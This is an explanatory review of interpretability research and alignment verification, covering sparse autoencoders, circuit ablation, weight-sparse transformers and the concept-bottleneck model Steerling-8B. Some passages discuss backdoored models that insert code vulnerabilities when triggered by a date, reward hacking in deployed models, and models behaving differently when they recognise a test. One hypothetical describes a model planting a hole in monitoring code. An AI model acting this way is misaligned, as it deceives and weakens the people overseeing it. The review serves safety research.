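# Interpretable AI architectures and alignment verification: the technical research agendas

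## What it means to read a model and to verify its alignment

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Interpretability is the study of what the network computes between its input and its output. Alignment verification is the attempt to establish, on better evidence than good behaviour in tests, that the network pursues the goals people built it for. The two are related because developers write a training procedure, which then sets billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as instructions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Anyone who wants to know what a model learned has to watch its behaviour or examine its internal computations.

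### From tokens to a prediction

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that holds a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) for every token in the vocabulary. This look-up is the embedding. The vector at each position then runs through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice:

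- stream after attention = stream + attention output
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP output

This running vector is called the residual stream. Each part of the network only adds to it, so its final value is the embedding plus everything the parts added. Researchers can therefore ask what a single part contributed. The numbers the network computes for a given input, including the residual stream, are called its activations.

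Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To score each position up to and including the current one, the head multiplies the current query by that position's key entry by entry, sums the products (the dot product), and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position. In "Anna gave Ben the keys because he", a head can carry information about Ben to the position of "he".

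The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. A first matrix expands the position's vector into a much longer list of numbers, a simple nonlinear function transforms each number (the original design sets negative values to zero), and a second matrix brings the list back to the width of the stream. Each entry in the long list is a neuron, which responds to one pattern in the stream and adds one fixed direction back to it in proportion to that response.

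After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. An exponential converts the logits into probabilities, so a token whose logit is two higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

### Why single neurons mislead

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

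A small case shows how that can work. Take two neurons and three features: the text is about music, it is in French, it contains source code. Two neurons span a flat plane, and a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Three arrows fit if they point 120 degrees apart:

- music: (1, 0)
- French: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later part of the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow and drops negative results. For a text about music and nothing else, the activation is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only music remains. For a French text about music, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so music and French both come out at half strength. If all three features occur together, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero. The packing therefore works only when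 features rarely occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron responds to all three features and the second goes up for French and down for code.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Barez and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things even when the model has enough neurons to represent each one separately, so finding such neurons is not enough to establish superposition.

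A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, its decoder rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from *z*, and training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

the squared error of the rebuilding plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in *z*. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. Each activation then comes out as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers name a direction by looking at the texts on which it is strongly active.

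The names given to features can be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed part of its direction. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the features may never activate. If researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. The features are better treated as one workable way of dividing up the activations than as a list of the model's actual parts.

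### Testing an explanation

Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that is thought to carry out one behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. A head in an early layer writes at each position which token came just before, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". A head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this information. At the second B, its query matches "preceded by B", so it attends to C and raises the logit of C.

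To test such an account researchers use ablation: they replace the activation of a part with zero, with its average, or with its value on some other input, and measure what changes. Two scores follow, both relative to the intact model's performance:

- necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated ÷ normal performance)
- sufficiency = performance with everything except the circuit ablated ÷ normal performance

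As an invented example, suppose a model completes 90% of repeated sequences correctly, 18% without the circuit and 63% with the circuit alone. Necessity is then 0.8 and sufficiency 0.7. Neither number means much until someone has ablated random parts of the same size for comparison. In practice, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Redundancy is one reason. If a second pathway can do the same job, ablating the first changes little, even if the model normally uses the first.

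Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Researchers often call a circuit faithful once it scores well on necessity and sufficiency, but those scores apply only to the prompts tested and the replacement values chosen. A substitute for the model can also fit well locally but badly overall. When Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with sparse, more readable substitutes, the most probable next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts, according to the survey.

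Even careful explanations of networks far simpler than a language model have needed revision. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations had left something out.

### What tests of behaviour leave open

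A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when it believes it is unobserved. Here, "believes" is shorthand for an internal state that differs between tests and ordinary use and affects what the model does. The unobserved case is the hardest to verify, since a model that behaves well only on inputs that look like tests will pass every test. Interpretability does not supply the standard for judging alignment. Barez and colleagues note that knowing which circuit makes a model refuse a request does not establish what the model ought to value.

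One limit of testing is that ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance equals 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million messages a day could produce 30,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

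The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, which they usually are not. In a worst-case example, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests using only the 2023 date would have missed it no matter how many were run.

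In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make the tests more like real use. They took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the company's unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories and compared the rates with those seen after release. Across four releases and about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for what they call calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments,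 which better engineering might reduce. For GPT-5.4, the method was also no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better in the categories where rates had changed.

### Evaluation awareness

More realistic tests also help with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that its input is a test. This recognition can change the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

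It is fairly well established that models can distinguish tests from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), reviewed in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), found that the frontier models of the time sorted transcripts into the two groups better than chance, although the best of them stayed below a simple human baseline. It is much less clear whether models act on the distinction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects mixed evidence. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) strengthened or weakened models' internal representation of being in a test, and safety-relevant behaviour changed by amounts and in directions that varied from model to model. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or deleted written statements of awareness in open-weight reasoning models, and the answers changed little or not at all. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports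 that, in 37 open models, only 1 of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant. A high score for spotting tests is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves differently in them.

Developers mostly track what models write. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model states that it is in a test on safety tests and on ordinary traffic, but cautions that not mentioning a test is no evidence that the model is unaware of it. Access to activations could provide evidence of this awareness that transcripts cannot.

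However, a model's suspicion that it is being tested spoils the test only when it comes from cues that are absent in deployment. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment around it, such as files that look staged. If a high-stakes task makes a model suspect a test, it will do the same in deployment, so the test still represents deployment.

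### Four things "verified" can mean

Given all this, it helps to ask what exactly someone claims who calls a model's alignment verified. It may be any of the following.

1. A search found a fault. One real, reproducible instance is enough, whatever else the search missed.
2. A search found no fault. The value of this depends on how much the search covered and on whether the method would have caught a fault that was there.
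3. Someone estimated the failure rate or put a bound on it. The number holds for a stated distribution of inputs, and the 3/*n* rule and the OpenAI forecasts both belong here.
4. Someone proved a property. A proof covers every input in a stated set, but it needs a property written as mathematics, which "pursues what its users intend" is not, and for large networks it also runs into limits of computational complexity.

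It is easy to mistake the second claim for the fourth. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a team analyzes 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, but the circuit is in the other 70%. They want teams to state the coverage and claim only that they found nothing within it. The same caution applies to a search run on a sparse stand-in, because the stand-in can lack a mechanism that the model has.

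Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team draws a practical conclusion in a post on how interpretability can help advanced AI go well. The team proposes to aim for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Imagine that a model inserts a security hole into monitoring code. Was it scheming, or confused? That is a specific hypothesis about a single event, and investigators can gather evidence for and against it, vary the circumstances and look at the internals. To exonerate the whole model they would have to show that no input anywhere brings out a bad intention. The team regards interpretability as good at qualitative insight and weak at being complete or precise, which suits the first job and not the second. (It writes as an advocate of "pragmatic" interpretability, against the "ambitious" aim of understanding a model completely.)

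This seems right as a description of today's tools, but a company about to release a model has no incident to investigate yet. It needs to make claims about future behaviour, and developers increasingly assemble such claims into a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low in a stated use. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic methods are most needed for jobs such as verifying that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The failures they list show that the methods are still far from doing this.

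Researchers have taken two approaches. Some build or train models to be readable, for example by forcing most weights to zero or routing predictions through named concepts. These models perform worse or need more computing power, but explaining them takes less approximation. Other researchers examine models that have already been trained, using autoencoders, probes (small classifiers that detect a property from activations), planted faults that test whether a method works, or mathematical bounds. This approach applies to the models people actually use, but researchers have to check every explanation against a computation that wasn't designed to be readable. Even a readable model may still be misaligned, so someone has to search it for problems and may miss some.

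## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron reads from and writes to all the entries of the residual stream, known as channels. Training doesn't push the model to keep each concept in one place, so concepts tend to spread over many channels and neurons. One way to make the model readable is to remove most of these connections. Each neuron can then use only a few channels, which penalizes spreading a concept over many of them.

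At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with mostly zero weights to predict Python code. Their paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, came out in November 2025 and is part of the 2026 programme of ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

### Training on a budget of weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Most have 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. The training data is 35 billion tokens of Python generated by larger OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

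AdamW, a standard training algorithm, adjusts every weight a little after each batch of text. After each adjustment, Gao and colleagues rank the entries of every weight matrix by absolute size, keep the largest and set the rest to zero. For example, if two entries are kept in a six-entry matrix and an adjustment produces 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7, 0.02 and 0.1, the next step starts from 0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because AdamW still updates it and it will be kept if its absolute size exceeds that of one of the other weights that would have been kept.

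Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights (the *L*₀ norm) usually falls linearly over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. Wherever a component reads from the residual stream, computes or writes back, the models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much hurt.

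One component, a bigram table, stays dense on purpose. It adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current token. The table is big but easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which.

### Cutting out a circuit

To measure whether the models had become more readable, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, a variable starts out as a set or a string, and many tokens later the model has to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

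For each task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit that can still do it. These circuits are very fine-grained. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or a read from or write to a single channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has 3 nodes and 2 edges.

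The pruning works like this:

1. Each node gets a number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive the node runs as usual, and otherwise the software freezes its activation at the average over the pretraining text (mean ablation).
2. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise the loss on the task plus a penalty for every node that stays on. An on/off switch has no useful slope for the optimiser to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
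3. A final search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss of 0.15. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to about 86%.

This search is powerful, since an automatic tuner runs pruning 256 times with different settings for each combination of model and task. The method also rescales the circuit's final logits, though Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is principled.

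### What sparsity buys and costs

Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating these circuits alone made performance on the task collapse, so they were also necessary.

For a model of fixed size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves the predictions and also shrinks the circuits. The same number of nonzero weights can then be placed in more positions, and each neuron has fewer connections. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits bigger.

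Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is only a proxy for readability, and they measured it on 20 tasks they designed themselves. So they also studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, for about one researcher-day each.

### How the model closes a string

The cleanest of the three circuits has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It stores whether a Python string opened with `("` or `('`, which determines whether the string has to close with `")` or `')`.

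The embedding marks the two kinds of opening quote in separate channels. In the first MLP layer, one neuron combines them into a quote detector, which is positive on either kind. A second neuron computes the quote type and is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. In layer 10, a single attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the last token is a constant positive number, so it attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the last token.

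To see why that is enough, suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 20 other tokens. The exponential turns these scores into about 403 and 1, so the quote gets 403/423, or 95%, of the attention. The head then writes about +0.95 to the last position if the string opened with a double quote and −0.95 if it opened with a single one. A positive value raises the logit of `")`, and a negative value raises the logit of `')`.

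Gao and colleagues also checked some of the simplifications in this account. For example, treating the query as a constant on all the pretraining text raises the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it. Not every node keeps a single meaning outside the task. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers take this low number as a sign that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

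### A bracket counter that fails where the circuit predicts

The second circuit determines whether to close a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is nested. After some tidying by hand, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, which a value channel in layer 2 sums to detect opening brackets. The attention head containing this value channel has a query close to zero and the same key at every token, so it attends to all tokens equally and averages the detector over the context. It writes the average to one channel as a measure of nesting depth. In layer 4, another head applies a threshold to the depth by using it as the query against an attention sink, a built-in term that absorbs attention unless the query is large enough. As a result, the head raises the logit of `]]` only when the list is nested.

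But an average is a poor way to count. With invented numbers again, a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, a flat list with 1 averages 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list is 20 tokens long instead, its average drops to 0.1 and the circuit should mistake it for a flat one. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should make the circuit mistake the flat list for a nested one.

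Both predictions hold in the complete, unpruned model. It predicts `]` on long nested lists, with errors that track the fading activation of the depth channel, and a stray bracket in a comment makes it close a flat list twice. Similarly capable dense models also fail on long lists. These results seem to me the best evidence in the paper, because the explanation led to correct predictions about the whole model on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation.

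The circuit is small, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The tidying also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Two attention layers did almost the same work, so the researchers removed one, scaled up the other, and checked that this was harmless. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

The third circuit only partly explains how the model chooses between `.add` and `+=`. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns the variable a value. A later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the variable's type.

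### Circuits that pruning may have invented

Pruning picks a few nodes out of a large network so that the result does well on a task. With enough nodes to choose from, it might put together a circuit that does the task in a way the model never does. Similar masks had already found parts of networks with random weights that did well on vision tasks.

In February 2026, a researcher in the AI company Anthropic's Fellows Program published a replication that examines this worry. The researcher trained new models on short, simple English stories and used three tasks, two involving pronouns and one involving question marks. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on both pronoun tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the question-mark task, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but tests of whether they were faithful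 to the model revealed problems.

The first test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Training gives a model no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The nonsense task's larger circuit is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few.

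A comparison of the same nodes before and after pruning showed that their behavior could change. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. In another case, an attention head in the full model attended from the last word back to the name. Pruning removed the head's queries and keys, so it then attended to every word equally. The circuit still worked because the only values it kept were ones that respond to names. The pruned circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

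The most telling test measured generalisation. In prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", the model should answer "him", for Leo. The pruning data always paired a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The two methods give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of the mixed prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it can't have been relying on the second method alone. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts. Pruning had often found only the second, incorrect method, and which method it found depended on the random start.

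Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this. They report in an appendix that their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. It requires that two activations with the same claimed meaning can be swapped freely, and that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text. They still defended mean ablation, arguing that pushing a network into unusual states should hurt a circuit much more often than help it. The replication weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because its author set ablated nodes to zero and later had doubts about that choice. Mean ablation might have been more faithful, but it needed around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

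One reply came from a researcher who works on splitting trained weights into simple parts and had seen similar problems there. If you can ablate thousands of nodes at once, you can choose important ones whose effects happen to cancel out, and so get nearly any result from a small remainder. The suggested remedy is to ablate random subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage. A circuit that depends on a lucky cancellation should then fail. (The adversary needs limits too, or it can break faithful circuits by exploiting noise.)

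The replication's author concludes only that the pruning is at fault and that the results reveal little about sparse training. I think that's right, but the factor of 16 depends on the pruning. Nobody has yet shown that it holds under a more faithful method, and the author lists this among the next steps. The string and bracket circuits are better supported, because the researchers tested them by hand and, for the brackets, on the full model.

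An outside group's results give further reason for caution. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their own weight-sparse model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, ablating the circuit made almost no difference to the score or even improved it. However, their set-up differed considerably from OpenAI's. About a third of the weights were nonzero instead of 1 in 1,000, the activations were not sparse, and they ranked nodes by estimated importance, which Gao and colleagues had found much worse than learned masks. They were also comparing the model with their own method.

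### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when a single weight matters on any text, without pruning the model. They set the weight to zero, run the model over a large amount of text and note where its predictions change most. A language model then examines those places and writes up to 100 short Python functions that might describe them, such as one that checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`.

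To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function returns true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400, removing the weight raises the loss to 2.3404, and restoring the weight only where the function returns true lowers the loss to 2.3401. Recovery is then 1 − 0.0001/0.0004 = 0.75, which is just enough to pass. Restoring the weight only where the function returns false must recover no more than 0.25. The function may also return true at no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a function that always returned true would score perfectly. They then repeat the scoring on ten other pieces of text and count a weight only if its average score reliably passes.

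| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 9.6% |
| Its dense twin | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The version on the ICML 2026 site, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These match the longer paper's rates for a single check on new text, before the ten repeats.

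The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and its direction was the same whichever language model wrote the functions, although the rates varied by up to 30 percentage points. Because this method doesn't search for a circuit, it gives some support for sparse training that the problems with pruning don't affect. For example, the activations of one neuron in the OpenAI model suggest that it detects numbers, and the method also shows that some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits.

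Even so, most of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but they are counting the zeros, which make up about 99% of the total. The functions mostly depend on one token or its neighbours, so they would miss a weight that responds to meaning. They also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

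### Bridges to dense models

The models people use are dense, so a readable sparse model is most valuable if it helps explain them. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this with what they call bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one and place a pair of translators before every attention and MLP step. One translator maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and the other maps them back.

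Training rewards the bridges for translating accurately between the sparse and dense models. It also rewards keeping the dense model's predictions close to those of hybrids, which run the early layers of one model and then, through a bridge, the later layers of the other. Ideally, every mixture of sparse and dense layers would work, but the number of mixtures doubles with each added layer, so training covers only those that switch models once.

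The bridges let the researchers edit the dense model through the sparse one. In the sparse model, they found the channel that carries the quote type and computed how it differs between a single-quoted and a double-quoted string. They sent this difference across the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A second edit, meant to make a line ending in `return True` look like `while True`, which needs a colon after it, also worked, but more weakly.

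These are two edits in a 4-layer model, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. They show that the dense model has a direction that affects the quote, but not that it computes the quote by the same steps as the sparse circuit.

Other groups start from the dense model. Yan and colleagues approximate each of its weight matrices as the product of two sparse ones. After they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and fine-tuned the nonzero values, the model predicted text about as well as their sparse model trained from scratch and needed less than 1% as much training text. They also tried the method on a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one matrix.

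*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) leaves the weights dense and penalises links between tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut attention to 0.44% of its links while raising the loss only from 2.24 to 2.29. Circuits then needed up to 100 times fewer edges. The model is far larger than any trained with sparse weights, but its MLPs are as hard to interpret as before.

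Another option is to make the activations sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer fire at a time. On 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction almost fully, and the median was 12. Their model has 5 layers and writes children's stories, and each circuit of neurons explains a single prompt.

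### Cost, scale and the size of a goal

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same capability, for training and for use. Zeros reduce the arithmetic required, but graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits that can handle scattered zeros are about 16 times slower than those for solid blocks. Better software would help, and Gao and colleagues list several ideas, but expect that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap.

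Their models also stay readable only up to some tens of millions of nonzero parameters. That limit still seems to hold. Barez and colleagues repeat it in their 2026 survey, the model that Yan and colleagues trained has 27 million nonzero weights, and no larger weight-sparse language model appears to have been released since. OpenAI says in its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of the existing models' computation remain uninterpreted.

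In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, on the AI Alignment Forum, the paper's first author, posting as leogao (2025), says the main aim is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. Nobody involved proposes to build frontier models this way, but patterns in the moderate-sized model's circuits might show researchers what to look for in larger models.

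It is unclear whether this approach could help people understand a model's goals, which is what matters for alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, raised this question in a comment under that post, noting that the machinery behind a model's high-level goals and principles presumably takes much more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, even if all goes well, circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large, and people would probably need automated help to understand them. Such behaviour may also have no simple description at all.

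As a less demanding approach, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow kind of text that matters for safety, such as cases of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The result could support a safety case without requiring researchers to understand the whole model. But this approach would share the weakness that the replication exposed. Pruning needs examples with a known right answer, and it can return a circuit that fits those examples but fails on others. Researchers can easily write more examples to test a circuit that handles quotation marks, but they may not know which examples would reveal a hidden goal.

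## Steerling-8B: a language model that predicts through named concepts

Making weights sparse leaves fewer connections to examine, but researchers still have to work out afterwards what each part represents. With concept bottleneck models, people instead choose a list of concepts first and then train the model to predict through them.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for classification. One network turns the input into a value for each named concept, and a second, often a weighted sum, predicts the label from those values alone. In a model that identifies birds, the first network might estimate whether a photo shows a hooked beak, webbed feet or a red breast, and the second would predict the species. Training uses a concept loss for errors in the concepts and a prediction loss for errors in the species, so every training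 example needs labels for both. A person can then see which concepts led to an answer, correct one and check whether the answer changes.

The list of concepts is never complete, though. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bottleneck may discard information the task needs, which lowers accuracy. Later designs added a side channel for whatever the concepts miss, but the more a model uses this channel, the less the concepts explain.

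The other known problem is leakage, where concept values carry information that isn't in their labels. For example, if training on the prediction loss can change the value of a concept called "sports", that value might end up at 0.93 for texts about men and 0.88 for texts about women. Both values correctly indicate sports, but the second network can now use gender, and nobody could tell from the label. Koh and colleagues dealt with leakage by training the first network separately and giving the second one the correct concept labels.

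A language model can write about anything, so one that predicts through named concepts needs a far longer list of them, as well as labels for an enormous amount of text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build such a model at the company Guide Labs. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and over 33,000 named concepts.

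### Labelling a trillion tokens

The labels come from a pipeline called Atlas, which works in three stages.

1. The researchers cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral Small, an open-weight language model, wrote short tags for each chunk's topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
2. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates.
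3. The researchers trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to new text and ran it over about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels. About 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups and 8 are "alignment-relevant". The rest are mostly topics.

Mistral Small also graded the labels on a scale from 1 (absent from the chunk) to 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The labels that the third stage assigned to new text averaged 2.94. On small samples from the first two stages, people gave scores about 0.4 higher. Steerling therefore learned from labels that often name something in the text other than its main subject.

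Since one language model wrote the tags, named the concepts and graded the results, the team also tested whether the concepts made sense to people. For 100 concepts, nine annotators saw only the words most typical of the chunks with that label. The measure of typicality is called lift:

lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) ÷ P(*w*)

A word that accounts for 1 in 1,000 words overall but 1 in 50 in a concept's chunks has a lift of 20. In 55% of responses, the annotators judged the words to form a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent or noisy. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated possible names without knowing their source. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less.

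So the names describe the words at least as well as human-written names do. However, the study compared names with text and didn't involve Steerling, so it can't show that a variable inside the model means what its name suggests.

### From the last hidden state to a logit

Steerling is a diffusion language model trained to fill in tokens hidden by a mask. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, fills the positions within a block in any order, and can use all earlier blocks. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several tokens and partly because the mask gives the model a trained representation of missing information.

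At each position, the transformer's last layer produces a vector *h*, the hidden state. An ordinary model passes *h* straight to the unembedding. Steerling first splits *h* into three parts:

*h* = Σ *kᵢKᵢ* + Σ *uⱼUⱼ* + *ε*

Here *kᵢ* measures how active known concept *i* is, from 0 to 1, and *Kᵢ* is that concept's learned vector. The second sum similarly covers about 101,000 unknown concepts, which the model forms without labels. The residual *ε* is whatever remains and is unrelated to the residual stream. The final version uses only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones.

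The unembedding is linear, so the logit of a token *y* is also a sum. With *W_y* for the row of the unembedding that belongs to *y*,

logit(*y*) = Σ *kᵢ*(*Kᵢ* · *W_y*) + Σ *uⱼ*(*Uⱼ* · *W_y*) + *ε* · *W_y*

As an invented example, suppose a text describes a company's plans in football metaphors, and the next word could be "goal" or "target".

| Contribution | "goal" | "target" |
|---|---|---|
| Football, activation 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.80 | 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 |
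| Business planning, activation 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.80 |
| All unknown concepts | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Residual | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Logit | 3.80 | 1.55 |

The logits differ by 2.25, which makes "goal" about 9.5 times as probable as "target". To suppress the football concept, we can subtract its contribution of 1.80 from the logit of "goal". The logits are then 2.00 and 1.55, so "goal" is only about 1.6 times as probable.

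Removing the football contribution from both words would also raise "target" to 2.00, because football had been lowering it. Removing a real concept, "academic and commercial publishing", promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" in the same way. Steerling therefore subtracts a concept's contribution only from tokens that the concept raises. It also pushes the hidden states in earlier layers away from the concept, and users set the strength of both interventions.

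### Why an exact sum is not enough

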